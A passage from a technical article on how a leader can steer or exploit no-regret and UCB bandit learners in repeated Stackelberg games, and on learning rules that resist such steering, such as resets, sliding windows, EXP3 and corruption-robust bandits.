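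The learner in the table has zero regret. It gained 1,000 from Left in the first half, lost 1,000 on Left after the switch and earned 0 from Right, for a total of 0, and no single action would have earned more. But its swap regret is 9,000, because Mid would have earned 1 in each of the 9,000 rounds in which the learner played Right.

### Learners that hold the leader to V

Deng and colleagues proved that a leader can't beat V by an amount proportional to T if the learner has no swap regret. Their proof groups the rounds by the learner's action and averages the leader's play within each group. If swap regret is low, Right must be nearly a best response to the leader's average mixture over the rounds in which the learner played Right, because otherwise the learner would have gained a lot by switching to another action in those rounds. V is the most the leader can earn from any mixture when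 the follower best-responds, so the leader's average payoff over those rounds can't be much above V. The same holds for every other action.

An ordinary no-regret guarantee is enough if the learner has only two actions. The possible replacements are then to always play column 1, always play column 2, or swap the two columns. Swapping them gains the sum of what the other two replacements gain, so low regret implies low swap regret. An ordinary guarantee is also enough in constant-sum games, where the players' payoffs always add up to the same number.

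*Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider, 2025) summarises the earlier work as showing that, in larger games, a learner must have no swap regret to prevent opponents from gaining by manipulating it.

### Why these limits don't apply to UCB

Matching pennies is a constant-sum game with two actions, so a leader can average at most 0.5 in the long run against any no-regret learner, however well the leader knows the learner's rule. Against UCB, an anticipating leader averages 1. In the two-by-two game, a leader can average at most 10/11 against a no-regret learner, but an anticipating leader averages almost 1 against UCB.

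These theorems do not apply to UCB because, like every deterministic rule, it can have linear regret against an opponent that reacts to it. The leader can still guarantee nearly V against UCB1, because doing so only requires playing the same mixed strategy in every round.

In the rounds where a no-swap-regret learner plays an action, that action must do about as well as any other action would have done against the same leader play. UCB lacks this guarantee because it compares an action only with the other actions' records, which contain their payoffs from when the follower last tried them. The leader can therefore hold each of those records down to the action's punishment payoff, even if the action would yield much more in all the other rounds.

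UCB isn't mean-based either, because the mean-based totals include rewards from actions the learner didn't play. (A learner that sees only its own rewards can still be mean-based. EXP3, a randomised rule, does this by estimating the missing rewards.) The Left, Mid and Right game shows how much this matters. The UCB follower in the table below has c = 0.2 and receives noiseless rewards rescaled to between 0 and 1.

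| Leader's plan over 20,000 rounds | Leader's total if the learner plays the action with the best total | Leader's total against UCB |
|---|---|---|
| Top for 10,000 rounds, then Bottom | 18,000 | about 17,800 |
| Top for 3,000 rounds, then Bottom | −22,600 | about 33,200 |

The leader gets similar totals against the two learners if it switches halfway. If it switches after 3,000 rounds, Mid's total rises back to zero by round 6,000 for the learner that tracks every action. That learner then plays Mid for the remaining 14,000 rounds, and the leader loses 2 in each.

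The UCB follower has tried Mid twice by round 3,000 and received the lowest possible reward both times. Mid's index is therefore still only 0.445 in round 20,000, while Right always gives a rescaled reward of 0.5. The follower never tries Mid again, although Mid has given the maximum reward since the switch. The follower's total reward is about 0 on the original scale, whereas playing Mid throughout would have given 14,000.

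With c = √2, this plan would fail because the follower would explore more and return to Mid as soon as the leader switched. An anticipating leader succeeds with either value of c by playing Bottom except when the follower is about to try Mid. It earns about 39,600 with c = √2 and, if the follower breaks ties in a known order, 39,988 with c = 0.2.

### When the leader doesn't know the learner's payoffs

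All these plans require the leader to know the follower's payoffs. Zhang and colleagues prove that a leader without this knowledge can't reach V against every no-regret learner. Their proof uses two games that differ only in the follower's payoffs, shown below with their small constant set to 0.1.

| Actions played | Leader | Follower in game 1 | Follower in game 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1, column 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
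| Row 1, column 2 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Row 2, column 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Row 2, column 2 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |

In game 1, column 2 is always better for the follower, so the leader's best commitment is row 2, which earns 0.1. In game 2, the leader can do much better by playing each row half the time, because the follower is then willing to play column 1 and the leader gets 0.5.

Suppose the learner plays column 2 as long as the leader keeps almost entirely to row 2, and switches to a standard no-regret rule if the leader departs from row 2 too often. The learner has almost no regret against a leader that keeps to row 2, because column 2 is the best response to row 2 in both games. The switch keeps its regret low against every other opponent. A leader that does well in game 1 must keep to row 2. It sees the same behaviour in game 2, so it keeps to row 2 there too and loses 0.4 per round.

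The threshold for switching depends on the leader's algorithm, so the proof finds a learner to defeat each leader rather than a single learner that defeats every leader. Zhang and colleagues also note that a leader that knew which game it was playing could reach V in either game.

A UCB follower would reveal almost immediately which game is being played. Suppose the leader plays row 1 in the first two rounds, while the follower tries each column once. The bonuses are then equal, so without noise the follower's third choice is the column that gave the higher reward, which is column 2 in game 1 and column 1 in game 2.

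Partial knowledge of the learning rule can also be enough against other learners. In each round, a multiplicative-weights learner changes the ratio between the probabilities of two actions by a factor of e^(η × the difference in their payoffs). A leader that sees these probabilities and knows η can calculate the difference from the logarithm of that factor. Zhang and colleagues use this idea for mirror ascent, a wider family of rules, and repeat each measurement to average out noise. The leader recovers only the payoff differences between the learner's actions, which are enough to predict best responses. It then commits to a mixed strategy with a safety margin larger than its estimation error.

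If a learner has two actions and always moves towards the better response to the leader's last mixture, the leader can use binary search to find the mixture that makes the learner indifferent. The leader tries a mixture, sees which way the learner moves and halves the interval that contains the point of indifference. In the two-by-two game, ten trials would locate this point, 10/11, to within 0.001.

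### Learners that are slow to forget

Testing how a mean-based learner responds to a new mixture is much slower, because the learner responds to the leader's average play over the whole run. Suppose the leader has played row 1 for 1,000 rounds and wants to see how the learner responds to a mixture that plays row 2 80% of the time. It must play row 2 for the next 4,000 rounds to reach that average. To then test a mixture that plays row 2 20% of the time, it must play row 1 for another 15,000 rounds. Each test takes time proportional to the length of the run so far, so when successive mixtures are far apart, the total time grows exponentially with the number of tests.

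*Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023) describes a game in which a leader needs exponentially many rounds, in the number of actions, to find its Stackelberg strategy against a mean-based learner, but only polynomially many against any no-swap-regret learner. In this game, the no-swap-regret guarantee prevents the leader from beating V but also helps it find its Stackelberg strategy faster.

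A leader can avoid large jumps by changing its average play in small steps. Ananthakrishnan, Dagan and Yang (2025), in *Learning Local Stackelberg Equilibria from Repeated Interactions with a Learning Agent*, show that the leader can then find a commitment that no small change would improve by much. Under some assumptions about the game's geometry, the number of rounds this takes is polynomial in the size of the game but exponential in 1/ε, where ε is the accuracy. They prove that the exponential dependence is unavoidable. A locally best commitment may be worse than the best one overall, though in standard security games the two give the leader the same payoff.

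With an accurate simulator of the learner, the leader can skip most of this testing. Handina, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners*, prove that in a large class of games, a simulator reduces the number of interactions needed from exponential to polynomial. A leader that knows a UCB follower's payoffs, record and exploration constant already has such a simulator. But this information may be wrong, and a leader that relies on a prediction of the learner's payoffs can't in general guarantee both near-Stackelberg earnings when the prediction is accurate and low regret of its own when it isn't.

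### How hard it is to compute the best plan

Even a leader that knows the payoffs and the learning rule may be unable to compute its best sequence of actions. In *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners*, Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman (2025) proved that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm playing against a multiplicative weights learner can always get within a small constant of the best achievable average payoff per round. Their proof encodes a version of the travelling salesman problem in the game, and the result holds even when the learner changes its behaviour very slowly.

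The hardness result of Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis for mean-based learners extends this one and holds even when the leader may use mixed strategies. In their games, each action that the leader can build up and exploit represents a point in a network. If the leader builds up the actions for two linked points, the learner is drawn to an "alarm" action that gives the leader a payoff of zero. To get a high payoff, the leader must therefore find a large set of points with no links between them, which is a classic hard problem.

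*Planning Against Learning in Rank-1 Games* (Overman, 2026) studies a class of games that might be easier, in which the two players' payoffs add up to a number for the row multiplied by a number for the column. Nash equilibria are easy to compute in these games, but planning against a continuous-time version of multiplicative weights is still NP-hard, even if the leader must play the same mixed strategy throughout.

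Small cases are manageable. In Overman's two-by-two example, row 1 pays the leader nothing but pays the learner 1 for column 2. Row 2 pays the learner nothing and pays the leader 1 if the learner plays column 2. If the leader trains the learner with row 1 for a time τ and then switches to row 2, it earns

(T − τ) / (1 + e^(−ητ))

When ηT = 4, the best plan uses about 20% of the run for training and earns 0.55T, compared with 0.5T for the best constant mixture. The strong Stackelberg value is 1 per round, because the learner is indifferent when the leader plays row 2. Training therefore breaks the tie here, much as the honeypot did in Kocabay and colleagues' two-by-two experiment. Overman proved that every two-by-two game in this class has an optimal plan with at most one switch.

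Zero-sum games are also tractable. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis show that if the leader best-responds to the learner's current probabilities in each round, its total payoff falls short of the best possible by at most the learner's regret. Assos and colleagues list other cases with efficient solutions, including learners with a small bounded memory and some problems in auctions and contract design.

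Planning against a noiseless UCB follower is also easy when the game has a fixed size, because a few small linear programs give the steering value. In the hard games, each leader action changes the totals of many learner actions at once, so building up one action's total can disrupt the plan for another, whereas a UCB follower updates only one action's record per round.

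## Learning rules that resist steering, and what they cost

A honeypot works because old rewards stay in the learner's average after the leader changes its play. The simplest defence is for the learner to discard its records when the rewards change.

### Resets and forgetting

Kocabay and colleagues tested this in the two-by-two game, with a follower that resets when an action's reward drops. The leader followed the same plan as in the run with reversion, so column 1's reward fell from 1 to 0.45 at the switch. The follower left in round 1,005, three rounds after the switch, rather than in round 4,528. The leader earned 94,481.64, which is 527.04 less than the baseline leader.

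The reset also erased the surplus in column 1's record, which had helped the leader far more than the trap itself. Without a reset, the follower chose column 1 in 83% of the rounds after its escape. Judging from the published total, the resetting follower did so in only 52%, the same share as against the baseline leader, so the leader gained almost nothing in return for the payoff it gave up on the honeypot.

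A detector that catches every sudden drop larger than Γ − ρ prevents this kind of lock-in, even if the leader makes the honeypot less generous. Here Γ is the level of the rivals' indices, ρ is the reward after the trap lowers it, and the difference is 0.128 in this game. A honeypot builds up a surplus only if its reward α is above Γ, so the drop from α to ρ must be larger than Γ − ρ.

Such a detector is slower or less reliable when rewards are noisy. The follower in the experiment received noiseless rewards, so one low reward was enough to reveal the switch. If the noise had a standard deviation of 0.5, the follower would have to average about 75 rewards to recognise a drop of 0.55 with a one-in-a-million chance of error, and about 1,400 to recognise a drop of 0.128. A more sensitive test would react sooner but raise more false alarms, each of which would make the learner restart its exploration.

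A learner can also forget old data at a steady rate, without testing for anything. Sliding-window UCB, which Garivier and Moulines analysed, computes its means and pull counts from only the most recent W rounds, so lock-in can't last longer than W rounds, however long the honeypot is. With W = 2,000 and c = 0.2, the follower's single bad sample of column 2 would expire around round 2,000. The follower would then try the column again, and lock-in would last about 1,000 rounds instead of 3,525.

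The drawback is that this learner never stops exploring. In an ordinary bandit problem with two arms and a gap of 0.1, it pulls the worse arm about 24 times per window, or 2,400 times in 200,000 rounds. Plain UCB with the same c pulls it about 47 times over the same 200,000 rounds.

Neither defence does much against the anticipating leader, which always gives the follower 0.45 for column 1 and 0 for column 2. These rewards never change, so a change-point test detects nothing. With a window of 2,000 rounds, the follower tries column 2 again whenever a bad sample of it expires, about 200 times over the whole run. The leader plays row 1 on each of these tries and still earns about 199,800, compared with 199,997 against plain UCB.

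### Choosing at random

The anticipating leader must predict the follower's choice. EXP3, the standard rule for bandit problems with arbitrary rewards, prevents this by drawing each action at random. In Yu and Chen's version, the learner keeps an estimated total reward for each action. After each round, it divides the reward it received by the probability it had given the chosen action, and adds the result to that action's total. It then sets each action's probability in proportion to e^(η × total), where η is a learning rate, and mixes in a small fixed share of uniformly random choices.

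The division corrects for how rarely the learner tries an action. If the learner plays column 2 with probability 0.1 and receives 0.55, it adds 5.5 to column 2's total. This happens in about one round out of ten, so the total grows by 0.55 per round on average, as if the learner had played column 2 every time.

A leader that knows the rule and the whole record can compute these probabilities, but it must choose its row before the draw, so it can no longer play row 1 in exactly the rounds when the follower tries column 2. If it plays row 2 almost always, nearly every sample of column 2 is 0.55, and the follower learns that column 2 is better. In the long run, EXP3, like any no-regret learner, limits the leader to 10/11 per round in this game, but in larger games only a no-swap-regret learner is safe from exploitation.

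In Kocabay and colleagues' two-by-two game, the deceptive leader averaged 172,435.94 against EXP3, while the baseline leader averaged 89,671.03. The difference of 82,764.91 varied widely across the five seeds, but it is larger than the one against UCB, which at first sight suggests that EXP3 is a poor defence. However, the strong Stackelberg value over 200,000 rounds is about 181,818, so the deceptive leader still earned about 9,400 less than the theory allows.

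Lock-in contributed almost nothing, since on average the follower first left column 1 in round 1,070, just 14 rounds after the leader switched in round 1,056. As in the UCB run, the advantage came from the near-tie at 0.909. The follower chose column 1 in 95% of all rounds against the deceptive leader and about 49% against the baseline. The honeypot probably gave column 1 a lead of about 1,000 in estimated total reward, and the follower's first departure from column 1 was probably a random exploratory draw that left this lead intact. EXP3 compares totals, so later rewards don't shrink the lead as they would shrink a lead in averages. Its estimates are noisy enough to erase such a lead by chance, which would account for the wide variation.

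The follower lost very little by this. At 0.909, its payoffs from the two columns differ by 0.0001 per round, or 20 over the whole run. A regret guarantee therefore barely constrains which column the follower settles on.

EXP3 learns more slowly than UCB when nobody is trying to steer it. With two actions and 200,000 rounds, the bound that Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues proved on EXP3's regret is about 1,385. UCB with c = √2 has a regret of about 200 if the actions' mean rewards differ by 0.1. EXP3's bound grows as √T, and no learning rule can guarantee slower growth against arbitrary rewards.

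Choosing actions at random doesn't protect a learner from an attacker who changes rewards after each action is drawn. Ma and Zhou (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits*, study an attacker who needs to know only how fast the learner's regret grows. The attacker leaves the target action's rewards alone and sets every other reward to the minimum. If the target's reward is always at least ρ above the minimum, a learner with regret R then chooses other actions at most R/ρ times. For EXP3 with ρ = 0.45, this limit is about 3,100 in 200,000 rounds. Even if the target's reward is only the minimum, the attacker can succeed by also adding a small, shrinking amount to it, with a total change to rewards of order T^(3/4). They point out that a learner with a better regret rate is easier to attack in this way.

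### A separate record for each leader action

A follower can stay deterministic and still be hard to steer if, like the one in Yu and Chen's model, it sees each leader action before replying and keeps a separate UCB record for it. With A leader actions and B follower actions, its regret is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most of order

A · B · ln(T/δ) / Δ

where Δ is the smallest gap between the best reply to a leader action and any other reply to it.

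In the two-by-two game, the follower's two replies to row 2 are worth 0.45 and 0.55 to it. With c = 0.2, the follower gives the worse reply about 50 times in 200,000 rounds. A leader that always plays row 2 therefore earns about 50, compared with almost 200,000 against a follower that pools its records. Punishment no longer works either, because a zero received against row 1 doesn't affect the follower's next reply to row 2. The bonus in Yu and Chen's own rule is much larger, and with δ = 5% the follower would give the worse reply about 2,400 times, which is still only 1.2% of the rounds.

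The drawback is that the follower has to keep more records, 100 instead of ten in a ten-by-ten game. It also has to explore its replies to each leader action separately, even if its payoffs barely depend on what the leader does.

The defence also depends on whether and when the follower sees the leader's action. If it never sees the action, it can't sort its rewards by that action and must pool them. If it sees the action only after replying, it can't choose the right record in advance. But once it has learned the payoff table, it can work out what its other action would have earned and use a rule such as multiplicative weights, whose regret bound in this game is about 263, compared with 1,385 for EXP3.

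If the follower sees the leader's mixed strategy but not the row drawn from it, the leader can change its probabilities slightly every round, so that no mixture repeats and the follower has no record for the current one. The follower could get around this by estimating only two numbers per column, as the contextual version of LinUCB does, because each column's expected payoff is linear in the probability p of row 2.

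### Allowing for a limited amount of corruption

Defences against outsiders who alter rewards usually assume that they can't alter them by much. Lykouris and colleagues measure the damage by a number C, the sum over all rounds of the largest change to any arm's reward in that round. These changes can shift the average of N rewards from one arm by at most C/N. A learner that knows C can therefore add C/N to the width of each confidence interval, so that the intervals still contain the true means with high probability.

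This protection reduces the learner's reward even when there is no corruption. Suppose a UCB learner with c = 0.2 adds C/N to its bonus, with C = 1,000. In an uncorrupted problem with two arms, a gap of 0.1 and 200,000 rounds, it pulls the worse arm until C/N falls to about 0.1. That takes 10,000 pulls and loses about 1,000 in reward, compared with about 5 without the extra term.

To avoid this drawback when C is unknown, Lykouris and colleagues run about log₂ T copies of an elimination learner in parallel. The learner uses copy ℓ with probability 2^(−ℓ) in each round, so later copies learn more slowly but receive less of the corruption. If C is 1,000, the tenth copy acts in about one round in 1,024 and should encounter a total corruption of about 1. When a slow copy discards an arm, all the faster copies discard it too.

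In their bound, the regret due to corruption is C multiplied by the number of arms, squared logarithms and 1/gap. *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (Gupta, Koren and Talwar, 2019) replaced this product with a sum, and in later bounds the extra regret is of order C. *Adversarially Robust Multi-Armed Bandit Algorithm with Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds* (2022) has a bound of order R + √(CR), where R is the regret bound without corruption. This bound treats the corrupted rewards as the ones the learner actually receives. If only the uncorrupted rewards count, a loss proportional to C is unavoidable. For example, if one arm has reward 1 and another has reward 0, an adversary can make them look identical for C rounds, so the learner can only guess and loses about C/2.

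All these results assume that the adversary sets its changes before the learner draws an arm. Zeng and colleagues point out that this adversary is weaker than the one in the literature on attacks. The weaker adversary has to corrupt the best arm's reward in every round to keep that arm looking bad, whereas an attacker who sees the choice first has to do so only when the learner pulls that arm. The difference disappears for a deterministic learner like UCB, because even the weaker adversary can predict which arm it will pull.

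*Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) shows that, against the stronger attacker, a learner that knows C can widen its confidence intervals and keep regret to order ln T plus KC, where K is the number of arms. No learner can do better than order KC, because the attacker can hide the best arm's advantage during that arm's first C pulls. The learner doesn't know which arm is best, so it has to pull every arm more than C times.

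A learner that doesn't know C, the total amount by which an attacker can change rewards, has to give up logarithmic regret to resist attack. An attacker can cause linear regret with a total change about equal to the regret the learner would have without an attack, so a learner whose regret is normally about ln T fails against a total change of order ln T. To withstand more, it has to explore more even when there is no attack. Wang and colleagues give a rule with regret of order √(KT) + KC², ignoring logarithmic factors, and prove that the C² dependence is unavoidable for a bound of this form whose first term grows only as √T. An attacker with a budget of order √T, or about 1,000 in a million rounds, can still defeat this rule.

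*Maximum offset UCB.* Liu and Lai's defence, MOUCB, addresses attackers who swap the learner's chosen arm for another. The learner must know an upper limit A on the number of swaps. It first pulls every arm 2A times, and then adds to each arm's index a term of the form

(2A / N) × (largest plausible difference between any two arms)

A swap can change the expected reward by at most the gap between the best and worst arms, so this term covers the largest possible distortion. The regret is of order max(ln T, A). In a simulation with ten arms and ten million rounds, the attacker could make 2,000 swaps and the learner assumed a limit of 3,000. MOUCB performed almost as well under attack as UCB did without one. The initial pulls took 60,000 rounds, which was 0.6% of that run but would be 30% of a 200,000-round run.

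### Checking some of the rewards

A learner that can verify rewards needs no limit on C. In *Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification*, Rangi, Xu and colleagues (2021) let the learner pay to see the true reward in any round, for example through an audit. The learner can verify every pull while it explores, commit to the arm that looks best, and ignore all later rewards. This takes on the order of ln T / g² checks for each arm with gap g, and the regret is logarithmic however much the attacker changes the rewards. A version based on UCB achieves the same order without a separate exploration phase. Rangi and colleagues also proved that no learner can reliably keep its regret logarithmic with fewer than order ln T checks.

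A fixed number of checks B is not enough for some problems. Telling two arms apart takes more checks the closer their mean rewards are, and gaps smaller than about √(K/B) can't be detected. Against an attacker with no limit, the worst-case regret is therefore at least of order T · √(K/B). With no checks, an attacker who can alter every reward can always cause linear regret.

### Exploring at a constant rate

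Zuo proposes a learner that never stops exploring. It usually pulls the arm with the best average, but it pulls each other arm with a fixed probability ρ. Every arm's record then grows in proportion to T, so changes whose total grows more slowly than T eventually make no difference. With ρ = ε/K, the learner earns at least 1 − ε times the best possible reward, minus an amount that grows more slowly than T. A second version, quantal response, pulls each arm with a probability that rises smoothly with its average and has the same guarantee.

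Zuo tested these rules over 100,000 rounds on two arms that give a reward of 1 with probability 0.5 and 0.2. Whenever the better arm gave a 1, the attacker changed it to 0, up to 1,000 times. The figures below are calculated for that set-up, ignoring noise, and include UCB for comparison.

| Learner | Round in which the better arm looks best again | Total reward under attack | Total reward without attack |
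|---|---|---|---|
| UCB, c = √2 | never | 20,100 | 49,900 |
| ρ = 0.05 | 66,700 | 30,500 | 48,500 |
| ρ = 0.1 | 33,300 | 39,000 | 47,000 |
| ρ = 0.2 | 16,700 | 41,000 | 44,000 |

UCB pulls the better arm only about 500 times under attack, so the attacker uses about a quarter of its budget. The other learners keep pulling that arm until the budget runs out, and then need more unmanipulated samples to outweigh the manipulated ones. More exploration speeds up this recovery, but it lowers the learner's reward in every round, even when nobody attacks.

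### Why a budget does not describe a leader

A corruption budget assumes that each arm has a true reward and that changing it is penalized or limited. In a Stackelberg game, an arm has no true reward independent of the leader's play. Column 2 gives the follower 0 against row 1 and 0.55 against row 2, and both rewards are genuine. Verifying rewards can't help the follower, because it would only confirm what the follower had already recorded.

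One could still treat the payoffs against row 2 as the true rewards and count every use of row 1 as corruption. Each use changes the payoff of both columns by 0.55, so the honeypot of 1,002 rounds has a C of about 551, while the anticipating leader, which plays row 1 only three times, has a C of 1.65. It may seem easy for a follower to allow for so little corruption.

The leader can exceed any corruption limit C that the follower assumes, provided C is small relative to the length of the run. Suppose the follower adds C/N to its bonus for a column it has tried N times. While the leader punishes column 2, that column's mean is 0 and column 1's is 0.45, so the follower keeps returning to column 2 until C/N falls to about 0.45, which takes C/0.45 tries. The leader punishes each try, so the total corruption is 0.55 × C/0.45, or 1.22C. With C = 1,000, the leader gives up about 2,200 of 200,000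 rounds and earns 1 in each of the others.

The same happens in any noiseless game where the leader steers a deterministic follower of this kind to an action that isn't its best reply. Let the target action give the follower a reward of u, and let a better rival action give r against the same leader strategy and p when the leader punishes it. The follower tries the rival action about C/(u − p) times, and each punishment lowers that action's reward by r − p. Since r is greater than u, the total reduction is always more than C.

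A robust rule that randomises its choices avoids this trap because the leader can't time its punishments. The rule's guarantee still weakens as C grows, and the leader can make C as large as it likes through ordinary play. If the leader plays each row for half of a 200,000-round run, C is 55,000, and a regret bound of that order gives the follower little protection. EXP3's regret bound for the same run is about 1,385 and requires no assumption about C.
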